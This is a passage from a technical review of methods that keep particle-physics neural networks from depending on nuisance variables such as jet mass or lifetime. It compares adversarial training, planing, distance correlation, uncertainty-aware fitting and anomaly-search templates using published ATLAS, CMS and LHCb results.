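Some of these mismatches may be hard to notice. *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics* (Flek, Jungs and colleagues, 2026) searched for small changes to the inputs that would reverse a network's decision. The changes had to stay within the stated experimental uncertainties and leave the distribution of each input nearly the same. These changes reversed 2–3% of decisions in three tasks, and retraining on the altered events reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Simple cuts were much less sensitive to such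 changes. Because the search was for the most harmful changes, the 2–3% figure is closer to a worst case than to the error physicists should expect.

### Keeping the nuisance and fitting it

Instead of removing the nuisance, developers can give it to the network as an input. Physicists call such a network parameterised. One example is the tagger by Shimmin and colleagues that received the assumed Z′ mass. Dorigo and de Castro Manzano describe another, trained to find a particle of unknown mass that decays to a top quark and its antiparticle. It did about as well as a specialist network at the mass the specialist was trained for, and better at all other masses.

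An unknown calibration needs one more step, because physicists do not know which value to enter when they analyse real data. *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics* proposes the following procedure for a nuisance parameter z:

1. Train the network on events simulated at many values of z, with z as an input.
2. Choose a trial value of z, calculate the scores of the real and simulated events with that value, and put them in histograms.
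3. For each possible signal strength, calculate how likely the real histogram is, with a penalty if z disagrees with earlier measurements.
4. Repeat for other values of z, and keep the most likely z for each signal strength.

The last step is called profiling. It lets the data help determine the nuisance, and the classifier changes with each trial value.

In the simulation with opposite clusters on a circle, a classifier trained at an angle of 45° had an AUC of 0.978 at that angle but 0.924 at 90°. The uncertainty-aware classifier had an AUC of 0.978 at both when given the correct angle. An adversary could not be tuned to work well at both angles. The same paper tested the methods on simulated Higgs bosons that decay to two tau leptons, with the tau energy calibration as the nuisance. At the standard calibration, the ordinary and uncertainty-aware classifiers performed equally well, and the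 adversarial one slightly worse. When the calibration was wrong, the uncertainty-aware classifier still matched a network trained at the true value, while the ordinary one did worse.

A public competition on the same Higgs decay gave this approach a harder test. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) describes six nuisance parameters, three that distorted the measured energies and three that changed the amounts of background. Entrants had to estimate the signal strength, which is the number of Higgs bosons divided by the number theory predicts, and give an interval that would contain the true value 68.27% of the time. The scoring rewarded narrow intervals but penalised entrants whose intervals contained the true value too often or too rarely.

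*FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) reports that all three leading entries estimated the nuisance parameters along with the signal strength. One of the two joint winners trained a classifier on standard simulated events, and trained further networks to predict how each nuisance parameter would change the result. It then fitted everything together without binning the events.

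*Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* (2025) reports that the two winners' intervals had average widths of 0.46 and 0.50 and contained the true value about 67% of the time. The paper's own method, which fits a histogram of classifier scores, gave a width of 0.63 with the same coverage, though under a somewhat different test.

The competition was not a controlled comparison with decorrelation. Its rules also favoured modelling the nuisances, because entrants received a program that reproduced all six distortions exactly. Benato and colleagues acknowledge that the competition did not cover unexpected biases.

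### Training for the final measurement

Another option is to leave the nuisance out of the inputs but train the network to minimise the final uncertainty. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Development of systematic uncertainty-aware neural network trainings*, did this for Higgs bosons that decay to tau leptons. After ordinary training, they replaced the classification loss with the expected uncertainty on the signal strength, which they calculated from the histogram of scores and how 86 nuisance parameters could change it. The network can then use a feature that depends on a nuisance as long as the benefit outweighs the added uncertainty.

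In a test with one signal and one background class, the expected uncertainty on the signal strength fell by 25%, from about 0.61 to 0.46. As with tagger B, a small loss of statistical precision came with a much smaller systematic uncertainty. The statistical part rose from 0.29 to about 0.31, and subtracting it from the total in quadrature suggests that the systematic part fell from about 0.54 to 0.34. The network relied less on the visible mass of the tau pair, and the effect of the most important nuisance, a correction to one of the simulated backgrounds, fell by nearly 60%.

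With seven classes, the improvement was 12% for Higgs bosons produced by gluon fusion and 16% for those produced by vector-boson fusion. These figures are expected results from the CMS model of the data, not measurements of real Higgs bosons.

The method therefore depends on that model being right. The simulation may have an error that physicists have not identified, but that a large uncertainty assigned to something else happens to cover. Training may then shift the classifier towards events where the assigned uncertainty is small, leaving the error uncovered. The CMS physicists warn of this themselves, and Ghosh and Nachman extend their own warning to uncertainty-aware methods in general.

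Giving the classifier the nuisance as an input, or fitting its value, works best when physicists can simulate its effects accurately, the data can help determine its value, and the analysis uses the whole distribution of scores. Removal is simpler, and can be more sensitive if the analysis only counts events above a threshold and the nuisance is very uncertain. It also suits a peak search, which estimates the background from sidebands instead of simulation.

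## Comparisons of the methods on particle jets

Several groups have compared decorrelation methods on simulated jets, where they know which particle produced each jet. Their rankings of the methods differ, partly because the methods were not always given the same inputs or tested in the same way.

### Five decorrelated W taggers at ATLAS

The first broad comparison came in 2018 from the ATLAS Collaboration at the Large Hadron Collider. The physicist who led the study also describes it in a doctoral thesis, *Dark Matter and How To Find It* (Søgaard, 2019). The taggers had to separate W jets from ordinary jets with masses of 50 to 300 GeV and momenta of 200 to 2,000 GeV. Training used one million jets of each kind, and testing used another million W jets and 10 million ordinary ones.

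Three of the five methods started from a single jet-shape variable:

- One subtracted a fitted slope from τ₂₁.
- One used a threshold that varied with mass and momentum, so that 16% of the background passed everywhere. It applied this to D₂, another variable that is low for jets with two dense regions.
- One, called convolved substructure, reshaped the distribution of D₂ in each mass bin to match its distribution at a reference mass.

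The other two combined ten jet-shape variables but did not use the jet's mass or momentum. One was a neural network trained against an adversary, and the other was uBoost, a version of boosted decision trees. In boosted decision trees, each new tree is trained with more weight on the events that earlier trees misclassified. uBoost also adjusts the weights by mass, to bring the share of background that passes a chosen cut towards the same target at every mass.

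Without decorrelation, at a signal efficiency of 50%, the taggers with ten inputs rejected more than twice as much background as the single variables at momenta of 200–500 GeV, and about ten times as much at 500–1,000 GeV. Decorrelation removed most of this advantage. All five decorrelated taggers rejected similar amounts of background in the lower range, and the two with ten inputs rejected about twice as much as the others in the upper range.

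The threshold on D₂ sculpted the background least. Near its 16% target, the remaining distortion was close to what random fluctuations alone would produce. Among the more powerful taggers, the adversarial network sculpted the background least, followed by uBoost, which left some distortion near 100 GeV. Søgaard concluded that the adversarial network generally rejected the most background for a given level of decorrelation.

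That conclusion depends on the jets' momentum. In the lowest momentum ranges, the adversarial network was as well decorrelated as the threshold on D₂. Its decorrelation worsened above about 400 GeV, and its advantage in background rejection was clearest within that higher range. Most of the test jets had momenta just above 200 GeV, so results for the whole sample mainly describe those jets.

At the highest momenta, uBoost sculpted the jet mass distribution slightly less than the adversarial network did. Søgaard suspects that the training schedule was responsible. The network first learned to classify without any penalty for mass dependence, and the adversary then had to undo the dependence the network had learned, which was strongest at high momentum. uBoost balanced classification and mass independence from the start.

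Above 1,000 GeV, only the threshold on D₂ still worked well, and only when the cut accepted close to 16% of the background. A cut that kept half of the signal at these momenta accepted much less background, so it sculpted the mass distribution again.

The study does not show whether a threshold or an adversary decorrelates a given classifier better, because it applied the threshold to one variable and the adversary to a network that used ten. A fairer test would apply both to the same network. Klein and Golling later compared corrections with training penalties in this way, and the corrections did better.

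Decorrelating the single variables made them reject more background, even though it removed information. Two of the three methods also removed the variables' dependence on momentum, which had weakened them at high momentum. The gain came mostly from jets far from the W mass, and it largely disappeared when Søgaard measured rejection only for jets with masses of 60–100 GeV.

### Cheaper methods and more complicated jets

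A W jet has two dense regions, called prongs. Bradshaw and colleagues extended the comparison to jets with three and four prongs. Their two-pronged signal came from a hypothetical 200 GeV particle that decays to two quarks, and their three-pronged signal came from top quarks. The four-pronged signal came from another hypothetical 200 GeV particle that decays to two W bosons and then to four quarks. All the jets had momenta above 500 GeV, and the networks and decision trees received the same 11 jet-shape variables.

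The table gives the results for two-pronged jets. The times are averages for training one classifier.

| Tagger | AUC | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.872 | 409 |
| Ordinary boosted decision trees | 0.863 | 66 |
| Network with principal-component scaling | 0.829 | 421 |
| Adversarial network | 0.807 | 49,429 |
| uBoost | 0.783 | 1,495 |
| Network with planing | 0.778 | 406 |

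The adversarial network took almost 14 hours to train, about 120 times as long as the planed one, even though it ran on faster hardware. Developers also have to repeat the training at several penalty strengths to choose one. uBoost took about 23 times as long as ordinary decision trees because it trained 20 sets of trees, each for a different signal efficiency. The flatness loss of Rogozhnikov and colleagues avoids this extra training time because it requires only one set.

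Bradshaw and colleagues measured sculpting with the Bhattacharyya distance, which they defined by the same formula as the Hellinger distance. For two-pronged jets at background rejections above about 10, the adversarial network sculpted least, followed by planing, uBoost and then principal-component scaling. For three- and four-pronged jets, planing and the adversarial network gave nearly identical results, as did principal-component scaling and uBoost.

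Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that the two methods that need little computation perform about as well as the two that need much more. This is a fair description of how much each method sculpts at a given background rejection, but it leaves out how much signal survives. Discarding 90% of all jets at random would give a background rejection of 10 with no sculpting, but would be useless in a search because it would also discard 90% of the signal.

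For two-pronged jets, planing kept less signal than the adversary at the same background rejection. With half of the signal kept, the rejection was 15 for the ordinary network, about 10 for the adversarial network and a little over 5 for the network trained with planing. If the background were known exactly, a search with the adversarial network would be up to about 40% more sensitive than one with planing. That gain may justify 14 hours of computing for a final analysis, but probably not for a prototype.

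The decorrelated taggers also left considerable sculpting. At a rejection of 10, uBoost, the adversary and the corrected τ₂₁ had distances of about 0.1 (a 1/JSD of about 70). At a rejection of 100, their distances were about 0.25 (a 1/JSD of about 11). Some of this may be noise, because the test sample held only about 23,000 ordinary jets, and a rejection of 100 leaves about 230 of them.

Every method distorted the background heavily when the signal had four prongs. Few ordinary jets look four-pronged, and the cuts therefore removed nearly all of the background, so Bradshaw and colleagues expect the distortion to matter little in a real analysis. It could still matter in a larger dataset, where more background would pass the same cuts.

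### Distance correlation on the ATLAS task

Kasieczka and Shih recreated the ATLAS task with a simpler detector simulation and a narrower momentum range of 300 to 400 GeV. Their results for the earlier methods agreed closely with those of ATLAS. They then added planing and distance correlation, along with a more powerful network that classified jet images.

Distance correlation and adversarial training gave comparable trade-offs between background rejection and sculpting, both for the network that used jet-shape variables and for the more powerful one that used images. The penalty therefore still worked on the more powerful network. At one setting, the image network reached a 1/JSD of about 1,000 while keeping half of the signal. When Kasieczka and Shih required the strongest decorrelation, however, the image network rejected about as much background as the simpler one. The two penalties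 also performed similarly on images of top-quark jets.

The distance-correlation networks were trained six times at each strength, from different random starting weights, to see how much the results depended on chance. The spread was similar to that of the adversarial networks. uBoost gave consistent results at moderate strengths, but its sculpting varied so much at higher strengths that those results were left out.

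Planing did surprisingly well. Its single result matched the performance of the distance correlation penalty at the same level of sculpting, although a stronger penalty could reduce the sculpting further. Kasieczka and Shih caution that planing's success depends on how the other variables are related to mass, so it may not carry over to a different task.

The momentum range probably helped the adversary. ATLAS had found that its adversarial network deteriorated above about 400 GeV, which is where this test stopped. The test therefore cannot show whether distance correlation would have deteriorated less at higher momentum. Klein and Golling, and Kitouni and colleagues, later used the same jets, so their results are easier to compare but also leave out higher momenta.

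### Mass-dependent thresholds for a Higgs tagger

A correction after training worked better on a third kind of task. In *Interaction networks for the identification of boosted H → bb̄ decays*, Moreno, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used CMS's public simulated jets, which were produced with a detailed model of the detector. The signal was Higgs bosons decaying to two bottom quarks. These quarks form particles that travel a short distance before they decay, so the resulting tracks meet at "secondary vertices" away from the original collision.

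Their tagger is an interaction network that treats up to 60 charged particles and five secondary vertices as points in a graph. It calculates a set of numbers for each pair of particles and each particle-vertex pair, then combines them into 24 features that describe the whole jet. A final network turns these features into a score.

One study compared three ways to decorrelate a jet classifier from mass: adversarial training, reweighting the background to match the signal's mass distribution, and a classifier threshold that varied with mass. The threshold was set by quantile regression on the scores of the training jets. In that study, it was the most robust method and performed best.

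Giving the adversary the 24 internal features instead of the final score may have hurt adversarial training, because it imposes a stricter requirement than a peak search needs. Reweighting may also have suffered, because matching the background to a narrow Higgs peak leaves few effective training examples at other masses.

The table compares the interaction network with two versions of an earlier CMS design. The first used a small set of inputs chosen partly for their weak correlation with mass. The second used the same particle and vertex inputs as the interaction network. The table gives background rejection at a signal efficiency of 50%, and 1/JSD for a cut that accepts 1% of the background.

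| Network | Rejection before correction | Rejection after correction | 1/JSD before | 1/JSD after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, restricted inputs | 165 | 137 | 75 | 48,099 |
| Earlier design, full inputs | 853 | 467 | 4.4 | 15,171 |
| Interaction network | 1,029 | 540 | 4.5 | 29,265 |

Restricting the inputs made the uncorrected tagger sculpt the mass distribution much less, but after correction the interaction network still rejected about four times as much background as the network with restricted inputs. For this task, giving the network all the information and correcting its score afterwards worked better than withholding inputs that might reveal the mass.

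The correction lowered the interaction network's rejection by a factor of 1.9 according to these figures, but the paper's text gives a factor of 3.3. At a background efficiency of 1%, the share of signal kept fell from 82.8% to 75.6%.

The values of 1/JSD after correction look too good. The test sample contained about 190,000 ordinary jets, of which a 1% cut keeps about 1,900. Even with only 20 mass bins, random fluctuations among 1,900 jets would normally keep 1/JSD below 1,000 for a perfectly decorrelated score. The measurement may have included jets used to fit the threshold, which would force the right number to pass in each mass range. The values show that the correction works on the jets it was fitted to, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform on new ones.

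### CMS replaces its adversary

CMS used adversarial training in DeepAK8-MD ("mass-decorrelated"), one of its main taggers. The original DeepAK8 network classifies jets by the particle that produced them, using lists of each jet's particles and secondary vertices. In the MD version, an adversary is trained to predict the jet's mass from the features that the network extracts, and the network is penalised for features that help the adversary. CMS also used planing, weighting the training jets to make their mass and momentum distributions flat.

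The particle transformer relies on training with particles simulated at many masses rather than on an adversary. CMS compared the two taggers on simulated Higgs bosons that decay to four quarks through two W bosons. The transformer's rejection of quark and gluon jets was up to ten times higher, and its Jensen–Shannon distance was consistently lower.

The comparison shows that a tagger trained without an adversary can be both accurate and well decorrelated. CMS also changed the network's architecture and training data, so it is unclear whether dropping the adversary caused the improvement.

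Architecture and inputs alone can have effects this large. In the study by Moreno and colleagues, the interaction network rejected six times as much background as the earlier design with restricted inputs, before any correction for mass. *Particle transformers for identifying Lorentz-boosted Higgs bosons* reports that earlier deep networks achieved nearly a tenfold gain over simpler taggers at a signal efficiency of about 50%. To isolate the effect of the decorrelation method, developers would have to train the same transformer on the same jets with and without an adversary.

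Søgaard reported in 2019 that ATLAS was adopting the results of its comparison and intended to develop a common mass-decorrelated tagger for its searches.

### Moving from simulation to real jets

These rankings all come from simulated jets. Before physicists use a tagger in an analysis, they measure how its efficiency in real data differs from that in simulation. This is difficult for Higgs bosons that decay to four quarks, because no common particle produces jets similar enough to use instead.

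CMS therefore calibrated the transformer by splitting each simulated jet into smaller ones and correcting the pattern of radiation inside them. The Lund jet plane represents this pattern as a map of the angles and momenta at which a jet's particles branch off. The resulting ratio of real to simulated signal efficiency was between 0.9 and 1.0, with relative uncertainties of 7% to 23%. With a ratio of 0.9, a cut that keeps 50% of simulated signal jets would keep 45% of real ones.

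For decays to bottom or charm quarks, physicists have better substitutes for signal jets. In a 2025 paper on heavy-flavour jets, the CMS Collaboration combined three calibrations based on real collisions. One used machine learning to select ordinary jets that resemble the signal, another used jets that contain muons, and the third used Z bosons that decay to quarks.

These calibrations correct the signal efficiency, so they do not test whether the tagger sculpts the background. Physicists have to check that separately, and the result can differ from simulation, as it did in the CMS search with a 5% threshold.

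### Why the rankings differ

The comparisons used the same names for methods that differed in important details. The table shows how much the adversary and the test varied.

| Task | Jet momentum (GeV) | Adversary's input | Adversary's prediction | Mass distributions compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS W jets | 200–2,000 | Score and logarithm of momentum | Full mass distribution | Passing and failing jets |
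| Two to four prongs | Above 500 | Score | One of 10 mass bins | Passing jets and all jets |
| Recreated W jets | 300–400 | Score and momentum | Full mass distribution | Passing jets and all jets |
| Higgs to bottom quarks | 300–2,400 | 24 internal features | One of 40 mass bins | Passing and failing jets |

An adversary's inputs and mass bins limit which distortions it can detect, so a poor result for one of these adversaries may be weak evidence about the others.

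The choices listed in the last column change the numbers even when two taggers behave identically. Comparing the passing jets with the failing jets gives a larger difference than comparing them with all jets. For a small distortion and a cut that keeps 16% of the background, this lowers 1/JSD by a factor of about 1.4. The choice of cut matters more, because it favours a threshold fitted for that cut, while a training penalty is not fitted to any particular cut.

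Tuning is harder to compare, because an adversary has many more settings than a threshold or a set of planing weights. In the ATLAS study, the adversary's learning rate was five million times the classifier's, while Kasieczka and Shih used a ratio of about 33 for a similar network on a similar task. Both adversaries worked, but neither ratio would have been easy to guess. A group that does little tuning is likely to get poor results from adversarial training, whereas more tuning would barely change its results from planing.

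## Anomaly searches and nuisance variables other than mass

The taggers compared so far learned from labelled examples of the signal. In an anomaly search, physicists look for a new particle without specifying how it decays, so they have no such examples. The lack of examples makes the mass shortcut worse, because mass may be the only consistent difference between the samples a network learns to separate.

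Most of these searches look for a peak in the dijet mass, which is the invariant mass of a pair of jets. The network scores each event by the properties of its two jets.

### Training without labelled signal

Classification Without Labels (CWoLa) needs only two samples with different proportions of signal. Physicists choose a window of dijet mass and train a classifier to distinguish events in the window from events in the sidebands. If a fraction f of the events in the window are signal and the sidebands contain none, the likelihood ratio between the two samples is

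1 + f(L − 1),

where L is the likelihood ratio between signal and background. The expression rises with L, so an ideal classifier ranks events just as one trained on labelled signal would.

This argument assumes that the background looks the same in the window and the sidebands. Suppose 1% of the events in the window are signal. An event whose features are 10 times as common in signal as in background then has a ratio of only 1.09. If another feature is 20% more common in background at the window's masses than in the sidebands, background events with that feature have a ratio of about 1.2, so the classifier ranks them above the likely signal. Amram and colleagues warn that such differences will typically dominate the training because anomalies are rare. A cut on the score then creates a false peak in the window.

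Outlier detectors depend on mass for a different reason. They learn what most events look like and give high scores to events that look different. A common type, the autoencoder, compresses each event into a few numbers, reconstructs the event from them, and uses the reconstruction error as the score. Since the background falls steeply with mass, heavy events are rare and tend to get high scores. Physicists can give heavy events more weight in training, but the background changes by orders of magnitude across the spectrum, so the weights can become impractically large.

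The choice of variables also affects which events count as rare. Amram and colleagues point out that replacing a variable with its rank makes all its values equally common, so none is an outlier. Autoencoders also tend to give complicated events high anomaly scores. One trained on ordinary jets can detect top-quark jets as anomalies, but one trained on top-quark jets does poorly at detecting ordinary jets.

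An outlier detector is fixed before the search, so physicists can correct its score afterwards. This is much harder with CWoLa because the classifier depends on the data in the window, including any signal.

### Modelling the background inside the window

Physicists can predict the background inside the window instead of comparing the window with the sidebands. They then train the classifier to distinguish the real events in the window from this predicted background, called a template. If the template is accurate, the two samples have no difference in mass for the classifier to learn.

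*Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2025) applied this approach to collisions recorded from 2015 to 2018. An earlier ATLAS search had compared the window directly with the sidebands, which required features nearly independent of the dijet mass, so its classifier used only the masses of the two jets. With templates, the 2025 search could add measures of whether each jet had two or three dense regions.

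ATLAS built the templates in two ways. The first, SALAD, corrects simulated events by reweighting them. A classifier learns to distinguish real from simulated events in the sidebands, using their features and dijet mass. If it gives an event a probability A of being real, then A/(1 − A) estimates how many times as common such events are in the data as in the simulation. A simulated event in the window with A = 0.6 therefore gets a weight of 1.5.

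The second method, CURTAINs, needs no simulation. Its network learns from the sidebands how the features change with dijet mass. It then moves sideband events to masses inside the window and adjusts their features accordingly.

The search covered dijet masses from 2.6 to 5.0 TeV (1 TeV is 1,000 GeV) in seven overlapping windows. The cuts kept the top 10% or 2% of events. The largest excess had a local significance of only 1.26 standard deviations. When the physicists added enough simulated signal to give three standard deviations without a classifier, the classifier raised the significance above three for most types of signal.

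ATLAS excluded an eighth window, at the lowest masses, because it failed the validation tests. The collaboration attributes the failure to correlations between the dijet mass and the masses of the individual jets, which made the background there harder to model. When the classifier used only the jet masses, the lowest remaining window had a deficit of up to 2.98 standard deviations, which had not appeared in the test samples.

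In the strictest test, ATLAS trained a generative model on a small random fraction of the real events, which diluted any signal, and then used it to generate full-sized artificial datasets. According to Amram and colleagues, this revealed a bias at low masses that the other tests had not fully exposed. They caution that artificial data may be easier to model than real data, for instance because generative models tend to produce smooth distributions.

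### When an accurate template is not enough

A template removes the mass difference from the training samples, but the score can still depend on mass if the classifier's inputs depend on it. Oleksiyuk, Voloshynovskiy and Golling (2025), in *TRANSIT your events into a new mass*, demonstrated this with the LHC Olympics dataset, a public set of simulated events. The dataset's signal is a hypothetical particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV that decays to two lighter new particles.

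TRANSIT uses an encoder to turn each event into a representation that should contain no information about its dijet mass. A decoder then turns the representation back into an event, but with a different mass. Applying this to sideband events gives a background template for the mass window. A classifier trained to distinguish the template from the true background had an AUC of 0.520, close to chance.

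Even so, cuts on the TRANSIT score strongly sculpted the background. One of the inputs was the angular distance between the jets, which is strongly correlated with the dijet mass. A classifier that gives higher scores to distances typical of the middle of the window will accept more background there than on either side. Training includes no sideband events at their original masses, so it does not penalise this sculpting.

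LaTRANSIT, the latent version of TRANSIT, trains the classifier on the encoder's representation instead of the original features. A cut on the classifier's score changed the mass distribution by about as much as a random cut did. But with 3,000 signal events added, LaTRANSIT was less sensitive than TRANSIT at the same background rejection.

Oleksiyuk and colleagues attribute this to losing inputs that are useful because they correlate with mass. Since a peak search can't use that information, the real loss may be smaller. LaTRANSIT also allows tighter cuts, because they don't distort the spectrum.

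TRANSIT was also more than ten times as fast as most other neural methods for making templates. Speed matters because a search may have to repeat the procedure thousands of times for different windows, test datasets and random seeds.

### Gradient reversal in an anomaly search

Benne, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Adaptation against Background Sculpting in Anomaly Detection at the LHC*, kept the original inputs and added an adversary with gradient reversal. The adversary used the classifier's internal representation to predict either an event's dijet mass or whether the event came from the sideband below the window or the one above it. Both tasks used only sideband events, so they required no labelled signal.

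They tested three detectors on the LHC Olympics data:

- The idealised detector had a template made of true background events from the window, which only a simulation can provide.
- CATHODE learned from the sidebands how the features vary with mass, then generated a template for the window.
- CWoLa Hunting used events from narrow sidebands as its template.

Sculpting was measured by χ² per degree of freedom, which is about 1 if a cut changes the mass distribution no more than random selection would. Sensitivity was measured by the fraction of signal kept divided by the square root of the fraction of background kept, which is roughly the factor by which a cut improves the significance. This factor reached about 16 for the idealised detector when the data contained a lot of signal.

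The idealised detector sculpted the background slightly when it had four inputs that were only weakly correlated with the dijet mass. Adding the distance between the jets as a fifth input increased χ² more than tenfold, even though the template was perfect. In several runs the background had a pronounced dip or bump in the window. The table shows the results for all three detectors with the fifth input.

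| Detector | No adversary | Adversary predicts the sideband | Adversary predicts the mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised | Strong sculpting, high sensitivity | χ² close to 1, sensitivity almost unchanged | Slightly more sculpting, some sensitivity lost |
| CATHODE | Strong sculpting, high sensitivity | Much less sculpting, sensitivity largely kept | Much less sculpting, sometimes a larger loss of sensitivity |
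| CWoLa Hunting | Severe sculpting, almost no sensitivity | False peak remains, some sensitivity recovered | False peak gone in 5 of 10 runs, some sensitivity recovered |

For CWoLa Hunting with the four weakly correlated inputs, both adversaries made the spectrum approximately smooth without reducing sensitivity. The sideband task slightly improved sensitivity.

Benne and colleagues also tested LaCATHODE, which runs the classifier on a representation designed to be independent of mass. It gave the smoothest spectra but was less sensitive than CATHODE was with or without an adversary. The comparison was not quite equal, because CATHODE combined ten models of the background while each LaCATHODE classifier could use only one.

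The paper does not establish why predicting the mass worked better for CWoLa Hunting. One possible reason is that this classifier benefits from distinguishing events in the middle of the mass range from those on either side. A representation that recorded only an event's distance from the middle would help it do this, but would reveal little about which sideband the event came from. Predicting the mass has a similar weakness, but it also penalises information about mass within each sideband.

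The main practical difficulty is choosing the adversary's weight, λ. Benne and colleagues chose it partly by how well the detector found the simulated signal, which physicists can't do when the signal is unknown. When λ was too large, some runs could not detect the signal at all. Benne and colleagues suggest using simulated background to find the smallest λ that sufficiently suppresses sculpting. They tested only one type of signal and did not do full sideband fits, so the effect on a real search is still uncertain.

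### How much sensitivity came from mass?

*Learning the Standard Model Manifold* (Patel and Dorigo, 2026) studied an outlier detector trained only on simulated background. The detector turns 14 features of each event into an internal representation, which a diffusion model smooths by learning to remove added noise. A decoder then reconstructs the event, and the anomaly score is the reconstruction error divided by an estimate of its uncertainty.

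One anomaly detector includes a penalty for errors in the reconstructed mass, to reduce its score's dependence on mass. If the network always reconstructs the mass well, the mass contributes little to the score. This penalty and two other parts of the detector were then removed, one at a time.

| Version | AUC | Linear correlation of score with mass |
|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 0.59 | −0.10 |
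| Without the mass penalty | 0.72 | +0.07 |
| Without regularisation of the encoder | 0.71 | −0.07 |
| Without diffusion | 0.67 | +0.01 |

Patel and Dorigo attribute the rise in AUC when the mass penalty is removed to the use of mass. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because the correlation with mass was no stronger without the penalty, only opposite in sign, and removing the encoder's regularisation raised the AUC by almost as much.

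A second test gives better support. The detector trained without the mass penalty was corrected after training by reweighting events in mass, subtracting a linear dependence on mass, or both. Every correction lowered the best improvement in significance, so part of the detector's apparent sensitivity did depend on mass.

They also report that about 5% of the background passed the cut in every version, but this overall rate does not test for sculpting.

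### What experiments do in practice

Amram and colleagues describe a CMS search for pairs of unusual jets that combined several of these remedies. The search used an outlier detector and three weakly supervised methods: CWoLa Hunting, CATHODE and Tag N' Train. The weakly supervised classifiers used only features weakly correlated with the dijet mass. For CWoLa Hunting and Tag N' Train, CMS also reweighted events by jet momentum to remove the remaining difference between the two training samples. CATHODE's template was accurate enough without reweighting. CMS corrected the outlier detector's score after training.

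For some simulated signals, these methods improved the significance by up to a factor of six over a search without an anomaly score. They were generally at least a factor of two worse than classifiers trained on the labelled signal, and none of them helped for several of the harder signals.

CMS and ATLAS both checked for false peaks in real events whose two jets were far apart in rapidity, a measure of direction along the beam. Ordinary collisions produce more of these events than the new particles being sought would. Physicists also test the whole procedure on simulated background. For weakly supervised methods, Amram and colleagues advise giving all simulated events equal weight, as in real data. Ten thousand events with a weight of 0.01 represent the same expected number as 100 events with a weight of 1 but fluctuate much less, so a test that uses them could miss a problem.

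### Anomaly triggers

The LHC produces far more collisions than the experiments can record, so a system called the trigger selects in real time which to keep. ATLAS and CMS run outlier detectors in their triggers. These detectors favour events with high momentum because such events are rare, but the ordinary triggers already select many of them.

In *DECADE*, Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025) treat the momenta that the ordinary triggers use as the nuisance variables. They use quantile regression to set an anomaly-score threshold that varies with the momenta of the leading jet and photon.

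They tested it in simulation with two ordinary triggers, one for jets above 100 GeV and one for photons above 30 GeV. They allowed the anomaly trigger to add 1,350 events per second that neither of the others would have kept.

| Anomaly trigger | Events accepted per second | Share not already accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without DECADE | 1,620 | 83% |
| With DECADE | 1,420 | 95% |

The correction reduced the overlap from about 270 to 70 events per second. It also greatly increased the share of photon pairs that the combined triggers kept in events with at most one jet. For events with more jets and a total transverse momentum above 100 GeV, efficiency fell slightly compared with the uncorrected anomaly trigger.

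Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis estimate that the correction would take 8 nanoseconds on trigger hardware and could run in parallel with the anomaly detector. They present the result only as a proof of principle, because their simulation used more precisely measured particles than a real trigger receives.

### Particle lifetime at LHCb

A trigger can also bias a measurement of a known particle. The LHCb experiment studies hadrons that contain a beauty quark. These hadrons typically live for about a picosecond (a trillionth of a second) and travel about a centimetre before decaying. The experiment's trigger looks for two or three tracks that meet at a point away from the original collision.

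Albrecht and colleagues found that the networks in this trigger could learn to reject the longest-lived hadrons. The networks' inputs include quantities strongly correlated with lifetime, such as how clearly each track misses the original collision point, though not the lifetime itself.

A network trained to recognise beauty hadrons can reduce its training loss by giving long-lived candidates lower scores, even though a long lifetime should make a beauty hadron easier to recognise because its tracks start further from the collision. The average number of visible collisions per proton bunch crossing has risen from 1.1 to 5.3, and the software sometimes combines tracks from different collisions into one false decay, whose apparent lifetime can reach 10 ps. Genuine decays become exponentially rarer with time, so false ones outnumber them at long lifetimes.

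This biases lifetime measurements because it removes a larger share of the late decays. Suppose a hadron has a mean lifetime of 1.5 ps, and the trigger's efficiency falls by about 4% of its value per picosecond. Physicists who assumed a constant efficiency would measure about 1.41 ps, which is 6% too short. They can correct for a known efficiency, but they cannot recover events the trigger discarded. Late decays also give the most information about small differences in lifetime between two states of the same neutral meson.

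Albrecht and colleagues trained the networks with two penalties, distance correlation and moment decomposition. They used the quadratic version of moment decomposition and required the dependence on lifetime to be monotonic. This allows efficiency to rise sharply at short lifetimes, which the trigger needs in order to reject particles coming directly from the collision. Distance correlation penalises that rise as well as the unwanted fall at long lifetimes.

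They adjusted the thresholds so that every network produced the same amount of output data, then fitted a straight line to the efficiency above 4 ps for one type of simulated decay. The table gives the slopes and the efficiencies calculated from those lines.

| Tracks | Penalty | Slope (percentage points per ps) | Efficiency at 4 ps | Efficiency at 8 ps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | −2.5 ± 0.4 | 61% | 51% |
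| Two | Distance correlation | −1.3 ± 0.5 | 58% | 53% |
| Two | Moment decomposition | −1.1 ± 0.2 | 61% | 57% |
| Three | None | −2.2 ± 0.3 | 65% | 56% |
| Three | Distance correlation | −0.9 ± 0.1 | 62% | 58% |
| Three | Moment decomposition | −0.7 ± 0.6 | 64% | 62% |

Both penalties reduced the slope by roughly half or more. Distance correlation did so partly by lowering the efficiency at 4 ps by about three percentage points. Moment decomposition kept nearly all of the efficiency at 4 ps and raised the efficiency at 8 ps by about six percentage points.

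Albrecht and colleagues prefer moment decomposition, partly because it gave the flatter slopes. But the difference in slope between the two penalties is well within the uncertainties, so the better reason to prefer moment decomposition is that it preserved more of the efficiency.

### Differences between simulation and data

Sometimes the nuisance variable is whether an event is simulated or real. A network trained on simulation may rely on details that the simulation gets wrong. Developers can discourage this with the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues, using simulated events as the labelled examples and real events as the unlabelled ones.

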